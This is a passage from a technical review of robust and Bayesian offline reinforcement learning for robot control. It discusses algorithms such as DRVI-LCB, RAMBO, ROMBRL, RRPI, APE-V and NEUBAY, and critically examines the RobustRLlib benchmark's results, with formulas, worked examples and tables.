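Shi and Chi (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, weakened the demand for full coverage by adding an explicit penalty for scarce data. Their work, which appeared in a journal in 2024, covers problems small enough to store in a table. The algorithm, DRVI-LCB, counts transitions to estimate the nominal dynamics $\hat{P}$ and then works backwards from the end of the episode:

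$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \max\left\{r + \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}^{\sigma}(\hat{P})} \mathbb{E}_{P}[\hat{V}(s')] - b(s,a),\ 0\right\}$$

The minimum guards against changed physics, with a fixed radius $\sigma$. The penalty $b(s,a)$ guards against estimation error. For an episode of $H$ steps, and leaving out a logarithmic factor, it is proportional to

$$\frac{H}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{\hat{P}_{\min}(s,a)\,N(s,a)}}$$

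where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the logs contain that action in that state, and $\hat{P}_{\min}$ is the smallest estimated probability among the outcomes that occurred. Four times as many visits halve the penalty. An action that the logs never contain gets the full penalty of $H$, which brings its value down to zero.

The worst case may depend on rare outcomes. If one stride in a thousand ends in a fall, the learner needs many strides to estimate the risk, and the worst-case model can make such falls far more common.

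Shi and Chi prove that DRVI-LCB comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best robust policy once the number of logged steps exceeds the order of

$$\frac{S\,C^{\star}_{\text{rob}}\,H^5}{P^{\star}_{\min}\,\sigma^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $S$ is the number of states, $P^{\star}_{\min}$ is the smallest probability of any outcome that can occur under the best robust policy and the nominal dynamics, and $C^{\star}_{\text{rob}}$ measures how poorly the logs cover that policy. The formula omits logarithmic factors and holds for small enough $\varepsilon$. They also prove that, for some large radii, every algorithm needs at least the same amount of data with $H^3$ in place of $H^5$. For those radii, DRVI-LCB is within a factor of $H^2$ of the best possible.

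The logs now need to cover only what the best robust policy would do, instead of every policy, but they must cover it under all the dynamics in the uncertainty set. On a slippery floor, even a good policy spends more time recovering from stumbles, so the logs need examples of recovery. This requirement is stronger than the one for pessimistic methods in an unchanged environment. It also fits the actuator experiments, where broader data usually helped.

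The guarantee covers only the dynamics inside the uncertainty set, which depend on the distance used to define it. Shi and Chi use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the worst case can change the probabilities of existing outcomes but cannot add new ones. Suppose a careful step always lands the robot in a state worth 8, and a fall is worth 0. The step's worst-case value is 8 at any Kullback–Leibler radius, but a total-variation radius of 0.2 allows a 20% chance of falling, which lowers the value to 6.4. If ice causes falls that never happened on the dry floor, no Kullback–Leibler set around the dry-floor dynamics includes the icy-floor dynamics.

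Blanchet and colleagues named and generalized the combination of the two kinds of caution in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Their method considers every nominal model that fits the logs acceptably, and every change of physics within the chosen radius of each. It picks the policy whose worst result across these cases is best. In the long-stride example, the two kinds of caution are the steps of 0.1 and 0.2 that lower the value to 6.

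The guarantee again requires "robust partial coverage", meaning data on what the best robust policy would do across the uncertainty set. It applies to any sufficiently accurate way of estimating the model, not only tables. Finding the policy is difficult. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, build a general algorithm on the same principle but acknowledge that it is computationally intractable. They then replace its idealised planning step with estimates, and the two resulting algorithms were more robust in simulations than non-robust ones.

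*Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Shi and Chi, 2024) makes a similar extension to large problems that can be described with a limited number of features. It uses total variation and a pessimistic penalty, and its bound on the data required improves on earlier bounds by at least a factor equal to the number of features.

### Offline learning as a robust problem

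*Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same mathematics for a different purpose, to handle limited data alone. Its algorithm, DRQI, surrounds the estimated dynamics with an uncertainty set that shrinks as data accumulates. It trains the policy for the worst dynamics in that set, with the goal of finding a good policy for the nominal environment. DRQI's value for the long stride would start at 8 and rise towards 9 as the set shrinks.

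DRQI requires the logs to cover only the best policy for the nominal environment, a much weaker condition than RFQI's. Its bound is looser than the best known bound for penalty-based methods by a factor of $\sqrt{S/(1-\gamma)}$, which is 100 when there are 100 states ($S$) and the discount factor ($\gamma$) is 0.99. Panaganti and colleagues expect a finer analysis to narrow the gap. In their simulations, DRQI matched penalty-based algorithms when the data had partial coverage and beat them when coverage was full.

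DRQI shows that penalizing actions the data covers poorly can have the same effect as optimizing for the worst case over plausible models. A method can therefore be called "robust" even when its uncertainty set reflects only gaps in the data.

### Training against an adversarial model

The proofs for tabular problems do not carry over directly to robots with continuous movements. Several algorithms therefore learn a neural-network model of the dynamics and make it adversarial during training. RAMBO (2022), by Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, alternates between improving the policy inside the learned model and changing the model to lower the policy's return. A penalty discourages the model from moving too far from the one that best fits the logs. For example, if the policy relies on long strides, the model update makes them slip more while staying consistent with the logs.

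ROMBRL, the algorithm in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, keeps RAMBO's contest between policy and model but changes how the policy is updated. RAMBO treats the model as fixed while it improves the policy. ROMBRL calculates how the adversarial model would respond to a change in the policy, and how the weight on the constraint that keeps the model near the data would respond, then includes both responses in the gradient. In an ablation on Walker2d's medium data, alternating updates like RAMBO's gave the lowest return. Including only the model's response raised the return slightly, and including the weight's response as well raised it a lot.

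ROMBRL's theorem concerns the policy's return in the true nominal environment, which it assumes lies inside the uncertainty set. The radius needed for this shrinks as each state and action gets more data, so the theorem, like DRQI's, is about limited data. In practice, however, the researchers found that the radius should be larger when they expected larger disturbances, so it also allows for changed physics.

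They tested this by adding noise at deployment. At every step, the change in each part of the state was given a random error with a standard deviation of 5% of that change. If a knee would have bent by 2 degrees, the typical error was 0.1 degrees. The table gives average normalised scores over nine D4RL datasets. MOBILE and COMBO also learn a dynamics model but do not make it adversarial.

| Algorithm | Without noise | With noise | Retention |
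|---|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 92.8 | 93.4 | 101% |
| MOBILE | 95.9 | 85.3 | 89% |
| RORL | 89.5 | 78.7 | 88% |
| CQL | 80.4 | 77.5 | 96% |
| COMBO | 89.3 | 72.2 | 81% |
| EDAC | 93.0 | 68.3 | 73% |
| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 | 80% |

ROMBRL lost no performance, while RAMBO, which also trains against an adversarial model, finished last. CQL had the second-highest retention, although its pessimism addresses only the limits of the data.

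The retention figures are less reliable than they look. The rival algorithms' noise-free scores came from a public code library, but their noisy scores came from new training runs, so a failed run would look like an effect of noise. EDAC's scores had standard deviations of about 40 points on three of the nine datasets, with only three runs each, which suggests that some runs failed. RORL scored 24.9 on Hopper's medium-expert data but at least 100 on the other two Hopper datasets. Without the medium-expert dataset, its average under noise would have been 85.4.

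The noise was also mild and averaged to zero, unlike a stiff joint, which affects the motion in the same way at every step. The results are reasonable evidence that ROMBRL copes with small random disturbances, but they provide little evidence about how it handles lasting changes in physics.

The same paper added noise to its three simulated tokamak tasks, where scores closer to zero mean more accurate control. ROMBRL averaged −47.1, CQL −68.3 and RAMBO −167.6. RAMBO's result varied greatly between runs, mostly because of the task of controlling the plasma's rotation.

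In *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (RRPI), Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026) use an ensemble instead of a single adversarial model. They train several models on the logs and, at each Bellman update, use the one that predicts the lowest value. Suppose five models put the chance of a fall after a long stride at 5%, 10%, 10%, 15% and 20%. RRPI uses the 20% model and values the stride at 8. A further term keeps each new policy close to the previous one, rather than to the behaviour policy as in TD3+BC.

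RRPI averaged 89.1 over eighteen D4RL datasets, compared with 88.2 for PMDB, its best rival, and 68.0 for RAMBO. When Lin and colleagues replaced the worst model with a randomly chosen one, scores fell on every dataset, by between 1% and 72%, and varied more between runs. They suggest that RRPI beat PMDB because it better withstands extreme changes in the dynamics, but they ran every test in the nominal environment, so the scores cannot support that explanation. All the models learned from data collected on the same floor, and with enough data they would all estimate the chance of a fall at about 10%.

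| Method | Dynamics considered in training | Tests under changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| RFQI | Everything within a fixed radius of the nominal dynamics | Altered joints, damping, gravity and motor range |
| RAMBO | A learned model that stays close to the logs | Its published D4RL scores are nominal; the ROMBRL paper added 5% noise |
| ROMBRL | A learned model within a set distance of the best fit | 5% noise in the robots' movements |
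| RRPI | The worst of several models fitted to the logs | None |

### Are independent worst cases too cautious?

The worst-case Bellman update uses the worst dynamics for each state and action separately, a property called rectangularity. In a robust model of a walking robot, gravity can therefore be strong whenever the left foot pushes off and weak whenever the right foot does. Real gravity is the same for both feet, so the policy is trained for conditions that cannot occur.

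Consider a drone that has to pass two exposed corners to earn a reward of 10. The wind blows from one direction all day. A north wind lowers the chance of passing the first corner to 0.7 and does not affect the second, and a south wind does the reverse. The direct route is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 in either wind. A rectangular set allows the wind to turn between the corners, which lowers the worst-case value to 0.7 × 0.7 × 10 = 4.9. The drone would then choose a detour with a guaranteed reward of 6, although the direct route is better in either wind.

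Liu and Xu explain that the problem is worse with many states and actions, because the set then contains more transitions that could never occur. The usual defence of rectangular sets is that an algorithm can find independent worst cases one state at a time, whereas the problem with an arbitrary uncertainty set can be NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. If the rectangular set contains all the real possibilities, a policy's worst-case value is also a valid lower bound on its real return, though the bound may be loose.

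Other researchers have tried to remove the impossible cases without losing the efficient algorithms. Goyal and Grand-Clément assume that a few hidden factors drive the transitions in all states, so a change in one factor affects many states together. Ma and colleagues use a related structure for problems with many states. Zouitine and colleagues restrict how the dynamics can vary over time. Li and colleagues drop rectangularity entirely, so they can no longer use the state-by-state update and instead improve the policy by gradient steps.

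Liu and Xu assume that the dynamics are a weighted mixture of known patterns and that only the weights can change. If a floor's behaviour is always some mixture of "dry" and "wet", the set of possible dynamics contains only mixtures of the two. In an example with three possible next states, the mixtures form a short line segment, while the smallest ordinary total-variation set that contains them is an octagon. The assumption therefore makes the set at each state smaller and more realistic. However, the mixture can differ from one state to the next, so the drone's wind could still turn between the corners. Someone must also know the patterns in advance.

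The objection applies to some adversarial models more than others. RAMBO and ROMBRL use one network for the dynamics in all states and limit its average distance from the best fit, so making the dynamics worse in one state leaves less room to make them worse in others. RRPI picks the worst model again at every update, so it can combine one model's prediction for the first corner with another's for the second. Lin and colleagues themselves warn that rectangular sets can be overly conservative in large problems.

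Independent worst cases are more plausible for disturbances that change from moment to moment, such as gusts of wind or scattered patches of ice. But a worn joint or a heavy load stays the same for the whole episode, which also gives the robot time to notice the change and respond. A static policy cannot do this, however carefully its designers choose the uncertainty set.

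## One set of perturbations for many algorithms: the RobustRLlib comparison

RFQI was originally tested with stiffer joints, RORL with false sensor readings and ROMBRL with small random disturbances, so their results give little idea of which algorithm would do best on the same robot. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues ran versions of all three, along with seventeen other algorithms from their library, RobustRLlib, through one set of tests.

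### How the comparison works

Twelve of the twenty algorithms learn offline. Four of the twelve are standard: IQL, TD3+BC, MOPO and SynthER, which trains IQL on a larger, artificial dataset from a diffusion model. The other eight are meant to be robust. They include RFQI, RORL, RAMBO and ROMB, the library's version of ROMBRL, as well as four less familiar methods:

- **ATLA-IQL** trains IQL alongside an adversary that falsifies its observations.
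- **RSC-IQL** alters the parts of logged states that seem to have no causal effect, so that IQL relies less on accidental correlations.
- **FWM** uses a generative model to predict several steps ahead and trains IQL's critic on the predictions.
- **PLR-PVL** does the same with three generative models and picks one of them for each training target.

Each offline algorithm learned from about one million logged steps per task. The tasks were to control three walking and running robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d), open a door with a robot hand, move a ball through a maze and land a spacecraft. The eight online algorithms trained on the same three robots, but their other tasks used a reaching arm, a different maze and a racing car.

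Chen and colleagues trained every algorithm with five random seeds, froze the policies and ran each one for 20 episodes in every test setting. They averaged the normalised scores so that each task counted equally. They sorted the 220 altered settings, 110 for the online algorithms and 110 for the offline ones, into four levels of severity. For the walking and running robots, gravity was 0.9 or 1.1 times normal at the mildest level, then 0.8 or 1.2, then 0.7 or 1.3, and finally 0.6 or 1.4.

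The same level is a larger change in some tasks than in others. Hopper's motors had 60% or 140% of normal strength at the strongest level. In the offline maze, the ball's motors had 40% of normal strength at the mildest level and 5% at the strongest.

Of the 220 settings, 212 change physical properties such as gravity, friction, body size or motor strength. The other eight interfere with the commands sent to the ball in the mazes. None of the 220 settings falsifies an observation, so this main comparison tests RORL and ATLA-IQL outside the conditions they were built for.

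All the offline policies learned from unaltered physics, but some online ones trained with disturbances. DR-SAC, which is SAC with randomised physics, trained the three robots with gravity, body size and motor strength between 0.9 and 1.1 times normal, so its training already covered the range of the mildest test level. RARL, another online method, trains against an adversary that pushes the robot.

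### Robust methods lead, but the lead shrinks

The robust algorithms outscored the standard ones by an average of 10.3 points at the mildest level of perturbation and by 5.1 points at the strongest. Both groups got worse as the perturbations grew.

A group of algorithms can lead under altered conditions because it performs better in general, even if it does not retain more of its score. Suppose one group scores 70 under mild changes and another scores 60. If strong changes halve both scores, the lead falls from 10 points to 5, although both groups lost the same proportion. The robust algorithms kept a larger share of their score under mild changes only if the standard algorithms' average fell by more than half, which cannot be determined from the two leads alone.

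The averages also mix online and offline algorithms in slightly different proportions. Eight of the fourteen robust algorithms are offline, compared with four of the six standard ones. The two kinds are tested on partly different tasks, so the difference in proportions could explain some of the gap.

### Gain over a base and gain over a pool

Chen and colleagues also calculated two kinds of gain for each family of methods. The gain over the base is a robust method's score minus the score of the ordinary algorithm it extends, such as IQL for ATLA-IQL. The gain over the pool is the robust method's score minus the average score of all six standard algorithms, so it is also higher when the method extends a good base.

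The brackets in the table contain 95% confidence intervals, and the second column lists the methods behind the gain over the base.

| Family | Methods with a matched base | Gain over the base | Gain over the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | 3: ATLA, ATLA-SA, RSC-SAC | +5.5 [2.8, 8.3] | +9.5 [7.2, 11.8] |
| Online, disturbed training environment | 2: RARL-PPO, DR-SAC | +6.6 [3.8, 9.6] | +9.6 [7.3, 11.8] |
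| Offline, changed learning rule | 1: ATLA-IQL | +3.8 [0.8, 6.4] | +2.9 [1.3, 4.4] |
| Offline, changed data | 1: RSC-IQL | −0.1 [−2.7, 2.1] | +7.6 [4.2, 11.1] |
| Offline, generative model | 3: ROMB, FWM, PLR-PVL | +2.5 [−0.3, 4.9] | +9.8 [7.9, 11.7] |

The generative family shows why the two gains differ. Its three methods all extend IQL, and they scored 9.8 points above the pool but only 2.5 above IQL. IQL itself was therefore about 7.3 points above the pool, so roughly three-quarters of the family's apparent advantage came from its base algorithm.

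The gain over the base averaged about 5.9 points across the online methods and 2.2 across the offline ones. The evidence for a difference is weaker than these averages suggest, because two of the three offline intervals overlap with the online intervals and only RSC-IQL's lies entirely below both.

Chen and colleagues calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the five training seeds for each method and task. The intervals therefore reflect random variation between training runs, but not how much the results would change with other methods or tasks. For example, the figure of 3.8 is for ATLA-IQL alone and may be a poor guide to other ways of changing an offline learning rule.

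### The missing comparisons for RORL, RFQI and RAMBO

The gain over a base algorithm cannot be measured for RORL, RFQI or RAMBO because the comparison did not include a suitable base for any of them. Chen and colleagues did not run FQI, which RFQI extends, and they ran SAC, which RORL and RAMBO extend, only online.

Plain offline SAC would also be a poor baseline for measuring robustness. On Hopper's medium data with no attack, Yang and colleagues reported a score of 104.8 for RORL and 0.8 for SAC with ten Q-networks. A 104-point gain over that baseline would mostly reflect whether the robot had learned to hop at all.

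The two columns allow rough estimates for the missing methods if both weight the tasks in the same way. RSC-IQL was about 7.2 points above the pool, and its family, which also includes RAMBO, averaged 7.6. RAMBO must therefore have been about 8 points above the pool, close to plain IQL. ATLA-IQL was about 11 points above the pool, but its family averaged only 2.9, so the other two members, RFQI and RORL, must have averaged about one point below the pool.

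Chen and colleagues call RORL their strongest offline robust algorithm. If RORL did at least as well as ATLA-IQL in these tests, RFQI must have been more than 13 points below the pool. Such a low score would agree with the noise test in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, where RFQI came last, well behind RORL (62.3) and RAMBO (55.8).

This is consistent with *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, where RFQI usually matched or beat FQI. A worst-case update can improve a weak algorithm that still performs worse than a stronger one without such an update. RFQI even had a small advantage in RobustRLlib, because Chen and colleagues reported its best checkpoint but the final checkpoint for the other algorithms.

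### Changed versions of the algorithms

Several of the library's algorithms differ from the published ones, sometimes in the part that is supposed to provide robustness.

After the first 20,000 updates, RobustRLlib's version of RORL adds a behaviour-cloning term, absent from the original policy loss, that pulls the policy towards the logged actions. It also smooths over observation errors of at most 0.01, as in Yang and colleagues' benchmark policies, instead of the larger errors used to prepare the original for attacks. This version therefore has an extra form of pessimism and is less prepared for false observations than the original.

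In the library, RAMBO also has a behaviour-cloning term on at least four of the six tasks, including Hopper. On Walker2d, the weight on its adversarial training is zero, so the learned model is never trained to lower the policy's return. The library's Walker2d score for RAMBO therefore does not test this adversarial training, which *RAMBO-RL* (2022) describes as the source of the method's conservatism.

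ROMBRL differs from RAMBO in predicting how the adversarial model will respond to a change in the policy. In RobustRLlib's ROMB, the setting that controls this prediction is zero, which turns it off, so ROMB's result is weak evidence about ROMBRL.

PLR-PVL has a different problem. Chen and colleagues say it chooses among the three models by searching for bad but plausible outcomes, but the published formula favours better-than-expected ones. It picks the model whose predicted outcomes most exceed the critic's current estimates.

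The other methods with a matched base are also adaptations. ATLA and RSC were originally online methods, and FWM replaces the diffusion model in an earlier algorithm with a different kind of generative model. So none of the five offline gains over a base comes from a published offline algorithm in its original form. The gains show how much these additions helped IQL, which is useful to people who already use IQL, but they do not measure how robust offline learning can be.

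### Did pessimism limit the offline gains?

Chen and colleagues suggest that limited data, conservative updates or both may explain the smaller offline gains.

The comparison cannot separate the effects of pessimism and data coverage, because it never varies the strength of pessimism in any algorithm and uses only one dataset per task. The data for the three walking and running robots all come from medium-level policies, and the data for the door task come from an expert. The comparison also omits CQL, the standard example of an algorithm that penalizes unfamiliar actions.

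The base algorithm also complicates the argument, because IQL is itself conservative and every offline gain over a base compares IQL with an extended version of itself. Small gains could mean that IQL's pessimism already protects it against altered physics, which leaves the extensions less to add. They could also mean that pessimism worsens the performance of both IQL and its extensions.

Some of the difference may come from advantages the online methods had. ATLA and ATLA-SA, which build on PPO, trained for about five million steps, while PPO itself trained for two million. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because ATLA's designers had used it in their own comparison, but the longer training could account for part of the gain. ATLA-SA also uses the last 100 steps, which may help it detect a lasting change, whereas plain PPO uses only the current observation. The methods with disturbed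 training environments also trained under altered forces or physics, which no offline method did.

That last advantage fits the explanation based on limited data. So do the actuator experiments, in which broader datasets usually made the same conservative algorithms more robust.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers weaker support from teams of agents. It compares behaviour cloning, CQL and Oryx, another offline method, on tasks absent from training. CQL did best in a simulated warehouse, where data quality varied most, and less well in two environments with mostly expert data. The environments also differ in other ways, and the tests involve new tasks instead of altered physics. Still, the warehouse result would be hard to explain if pessimism always made policies generalise badly.

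Training one algorithm at several strengths of pessimism, on both narrow and broad data, would distinguish between the two explanations. Weakening the penalties without changing the data should raise scores under altered physics if pessimism is the main obstacle, but should help little and might do harm if the obstacle is poor data coverage.

### Does a method work best on its intended shift?

In the main comparison, ATLA-IQL, which trains against false observations, gained 3.8 points under changes that were almost entirely physical, while the three methods that target physics gained 2.5. The intervals overlap too much to rank them, but targeting physics clearly gave no large advantage.

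Chen and colleagues examined this more closely on Hopper, testing online and offline methods under the same 22 settings. They added noise or deliberate errors to the sensor readings and the commands. They weakened the motors by 20%, either for the whole episode or gradually. They also pushed the robot's torso with a force of 60 newtons and delayed observations by up to 16 milliseconds.

Among the online methods, DR-SAC did best under changed physics and delays, and ATLA-SA did best with false observations and altered actions. DR-SAC was designed only for changed physics, and ATLA-SA only for false observations. The best offline method depended on the type of shift, and most offline methods performed similarly to their base algorithms.

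Chen and colleagues conclude that the kind of perturbation a method was designed for does not fully predict which kinds it handles well. This is reasonable, although the detailed tests use only one robot. Somebody choosing an algorithm would therefore do better to test it on the perturbations they expect than to rely on its description.

### Several changes at once

In real deployments, several conditions usually change at once. A robot may have a heavier body, weaker motors and a slower connection at the same time. Chen and colleagues tested such combined changes on RORL and ATLA-SA, which they consider the strongest offline and online robust algorithms in their library.

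For Hopper, they adapted the settings of a system that transfers humanoid control from simulation to hardware. Each episode combined several changes:

- foot friction between 0.38 and 1.06 times normal
- body-part masses between 0.81 and 1.17 times normal
- motor strength between 0.84 and 1.14 times normal
- random errors in the torques
- a delay of one or two control steps, or 8 to 16 milliseconds
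- an occasional push of 119 newtons

In the second task, Pusher, an arm pushes an object to a goal. The changes there were much larger. The masses of the arm's parts ranged from 3% to 32 times their normal values, and the goal moved by 25 centimetres.

The combination lowered scores more than any of its parts, and both algorithms fell below half of their nominal scores. Changed physics was the most harmful part in both tasks. The second most harmful was delay in Hopper and the moved goal in Pusher, where moving the goal lowered the score by about a quarter.

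Combined changes can cut a score to less than half without making each other worse. If three independent changes each left 80% of the score, together they would leave 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%. In the Hopper test, delay alone removed about two-thirds of the score. Still, the results show that a policy can score lower under several changes together than under the worst of them alone.

The compound tests also don't show how conservative offline methods in general would perform, because RORL was the only offline algorithm tested and the library's version of it has the extra imitation term. A comparison with IQL under the same combinations would have shown whether RORL's special training still helped.

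### A camera-guided robot

Chen and colleagues also tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations of a two-armed robot inserting a battery into a computer mouse. The policy learned by imitation, without rewards, so its results are not evidence about pessimistic value estimates.

The size of a change to the images was a poor predictor of how much the policy's performance fell. The strongest blur altered the images by 13% and reduced performance by about two-thirds, while a change in brightness altered them about seven times as much and had almost no effect. Performance here means how closely the joints followed a recorded demonstration in a simulator, so a policy could score badly because it inserted the battery by a different route, or score well and still miss the slot.

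## Policies that adapt while acting: APE-V and its Bayesian successors

Most offline algorithms train a static policy, which chooses each action from the current observation alone. If such a policy pushes against a locked door, the observation stays the same, so it pushes again. An adaptive policy also uses the observations it has received since deployment, so it can try another door.

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) argue in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* that offline learning generally calls for adaptive policies, even if the environment never changes, because a fixed dataset rarely contains enough information to identify the environment completely.

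### Several environments that fit the same data

Suppose driving logs from a city contain many trips on main roads and only a few on side streets. The logs fit a city where the side streets are quick, but also one where heavy traffic often blocks them. A pessimistic policy stays on the main roads, while an adaptive policy can start down a side street and turn back if the traffic is bad.

Bayesian statistics gives each possible environment $M$ a probability. It starts from a prior $P(M)$, the probability before seeing any data, and updates it with the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

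$$P(M \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto P(M)\,P(\mathcal{D} \mid M)$$

The result is the posterior. The Bayesian offline objective is the average return over all the environments, weighted by the posterior:

$$J_{\text{Bayes}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid \mathcal{D})}\left[J(\pi,M)\right]$$

Worst-case methods such as RFQI use the lowest return in a set of environments instead of the average.

Maximising this average is equivalent to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. Each episode starts with an environment drawn from the posterior. The agent sees the ordinary state, such as its position in the city, but has to infer the environment from what happens. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP because the hidden part represents the agent's uncertainty about the real city, which stays the same throughout.

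The best policy for a POMDP generally depends on earlier observations, because they contain clues about what the agent can't observe directly. The current state and an up-to-date belief about which environment is the real one are enough to replace the full history.

### A ten-step example

Suppose an episode lasts ten steps, and the agent chooses one of three actions at each step. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.2. One of the other two gives 1 and the other gives −1, but the logs contain neither action, so each is equally likely to be the good one.

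Always playing safe earns 10 × 0.2 = 2. No static policy does better on average, because repeating an unknown action earns 10 or −10 with equal probability, and mixing the two at random also averages zero. An adaptive policy can try one and then keep the better one:

- If the first try pays 1, the policy repeats it and earns 10.
- If the first try pays −1, the policy switches and earns −1 + 9 = 8.

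The average is 9. Even the worse outcome, 8, is four times what the safe action earns, so a worst-case planner that could adapt would also try an unknown action. Pessimism prevents this only if it penalises each uncertain action separately and ignores how the policy could use the information it gains.

The answer changes if mistakes are irreversible. Suppose a wrong first try ends the episode with a total of −10. Trying then earns 10 or −10 with equal probability, an average of 0, so playing safe is better. A policy that maximizes the Bayesian objective also plays safe here, provided the probabilities used are right.

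### How badly a static policy can do

Ghosh and colleagues prove that the gap between static and adaptive policies can grow without limit. Their example is a corridor that extends $n$ squares to each side of the start, with an exit at one end. No logged trip reached either end, so the exit is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Each step gives a reward of $-1$.

An adaptive policy walks $n$ squares to the right and, if there is no exit, walks $2n$ squares left to the other end. It takes $n$ or $3n$ steps, for an average return of $-2n$. A static policy can't remember which end it has visited. If it always walks right, it never reaches an exit on the left, so it has to move partly at random. Its return is at most $-n^2/2$. With 100 squares on each side, the adaptive policy loses 200 on average and the static one at least 5,000.

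The bound applies to every static policy, so adjusting the strength of pessimism would not remove the gap. But the corridor was designed to make memory valuable. If the logs had included trips to both ends, a static policy could have gone straight to the exit.

### How APE-V works

Finding the best adaptive policy exactly is rarely practical, because a planner has to consider every possible sequence of observations and how each would change its belief. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, reduce the work by sampling possible environments during the search. Ghosh and colleagues instead avoid modelling the environments at all. Their algorithm, APE-V (Adaptive Policies with Ensembles of Value functions), works as follows:

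1. Train an ensemble of Q-functions on the dataset. Each represents one environment that could have produced the data.
2. At the start of an episode, give every Q-function the same weight. The weights add up to 1 and form the belief $b$.
3. Give the policy both the current state and the belief. Its training favours actions with a high weighted average value, $\sum_k b_k Q_k(s,b,a)$.
4. After each action, reduce the weight of Q-functions whose values fit the observed reward and next state badly.
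5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the episode ends. The networks themselves don't change.

An exact Bayesian update would multiply each weight by the probability that its environment gave to the observed outcome. APE-V has no model of the dynamics, so it uses the error in the Bellman equation:

$$b'_k \propto b_k \exp(-\delta_k^2), \qquad \delta_k = Q_k(s,b,a) - \left(r + \gamma Q_k(s',b,a')\right)$$

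where $a'$ is the policy's next action.

Suppose the two Q-functions in an ensemble disagree about two doors. The first gives door A a value of 10 and door B a value of 0, and the second gives A a value of 2 and B a value of 9. With equal weights, A averages 6 and B averages 4.5, so the policy tries A. The door is locked, which produces an error of 2 for the first Q-function and 0.5 for the second. Their weights become about 0.02 and 0.98, which makes the weighted values about 2.2 for A and 8.8 for B, so the policy goes to B.

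During training, APE-V draws beliefs at random, so the policy is trained on many different weightings. Each Q-function's target uses the belief after the update, so an action can have a high value because of the information it reveals, even if its immediate reward is small.

The Bellman error is only a rough substitute for a probability, because a Q-function that represents the right environment can still have a large error if it was trained badly. The update also needs the reward at every step, which a simulator provides but a robot in the field may not be able to measure.

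### What APE-V gained

Ghosh and colleagues first tested APE-V in a room with four doors. Each episode shows a photograph of an aeroplane, a car, a ship or a truck, and only the door for that class opens. The policy has 50 steps to leave. It has to classify new photographs, and the training images don't always give it enough information to identify the class.

APE-V had the highest success rate. It often succeeded even when only one of its five Q-functions was right about the photograph, whereas a policy that used their average got worse once most of them were wrong. A pessimistic policy, which subtracted a penalty for disagreement among the Q-functions, did worse than a single Q-function and sometimes stopped before trying any door. Updating the weights of an ordinary ensemble during the episode also helped a lot, but training the policy to adapt helped more. The policy trained this way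 tended to try nearby doors first, which saved steps.

The second test used mazes from Procgen, the set of games with generated levels. These are the success rates in new mazes:

| Method | Trained on 200 mazes | Trained on 1,000 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| One Q-function | 24% | 75% |
| Pessimistic ensemble | 23% | 75% |
| APE-V | 31% | 79% |

APE-V's success rate was 8 points higher than the pessimistic ensemble's with 200 mazes and 4 points higher with 1,000, though the 4-point lead is no larger than the standard deviation between training runs. Increasing the number of mazes from 200 to 1,000 raised the pessimistic ensemble's success rate by 52 points, so more varied data helped far more than adaptation did.

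APE-V's gains over SAC-N on D4RL were small. It scored 90.3 against SAC-N's 87.9 on Walker2d's medium data, and 69.1 against 67.5 on HalfCheetah's. On Hopper's medium-replay data it scored slightly lower than SAC-N, 98.5 against 101.8. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is minor and suggest that few important questions remain open on these datasets.

The D4RL version of APE-V is also pessimistic. Each member of its ensemble is a SAC-N agent that takes the lowest of several value estimates, and the number of estimates differs between members. Updating the belief therefore shifts weight between more and less pessimistic agents. On Walker2d's medium data, this did better than using any single member for the whole episode. That supports adapting during the episode, although a fixed blend of the members might have done as well.

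### NEUBAY: learning without a penalty

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) returned to the Bayesian objective and removed the pessimistic penalties. They illustrated the idea with two levers, where the logs contain only pulls of the first, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. Their ensemble disagreed about ten times as much about the second lever as about the first, so a large penalty kept the policy on the first lever no matter how good the second was.

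The Bayesian policy briefly tried the second lever before settling on one. Episodes lasted 100 steps, so this trial lost little reward when the second lever was worse and gained a lot when it was better.

Their algorithm, NEUBAY (short for "neutral Bayesian"), applies this to robots. It trains 100 models of the dynamics and rewards, then trains a policy with a recurrent network, which has a memory of the episode so far. Each imagined episode uses a single model throughout, so the policy can work out which model it is in and respond, as it would have to with a real robot.

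Without a penalty, overestimated values become a problem again. NEUBAY reduces this problem by simulating much longer sequences of steps, usually between 64 and 512. The training target then includes more predicted rewards and depends less on the Q-function's estimate at the end, because the discount factor shrinks that estimate with each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, an overestimate of 10 at the end adds 9.5 to the target after 5 steps, but only about 0.8 after 256.

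The models' errors can grow over long sequences, so NEUBAY stops a sequence when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. This limits how far training can go beyond the data, even though NEUBAY does not penalise uncertain actions. Lowering the limit to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the data stopped sequences much earlier. The average score on D4RL's walking and running tasks then fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the estimated values were often far too high.

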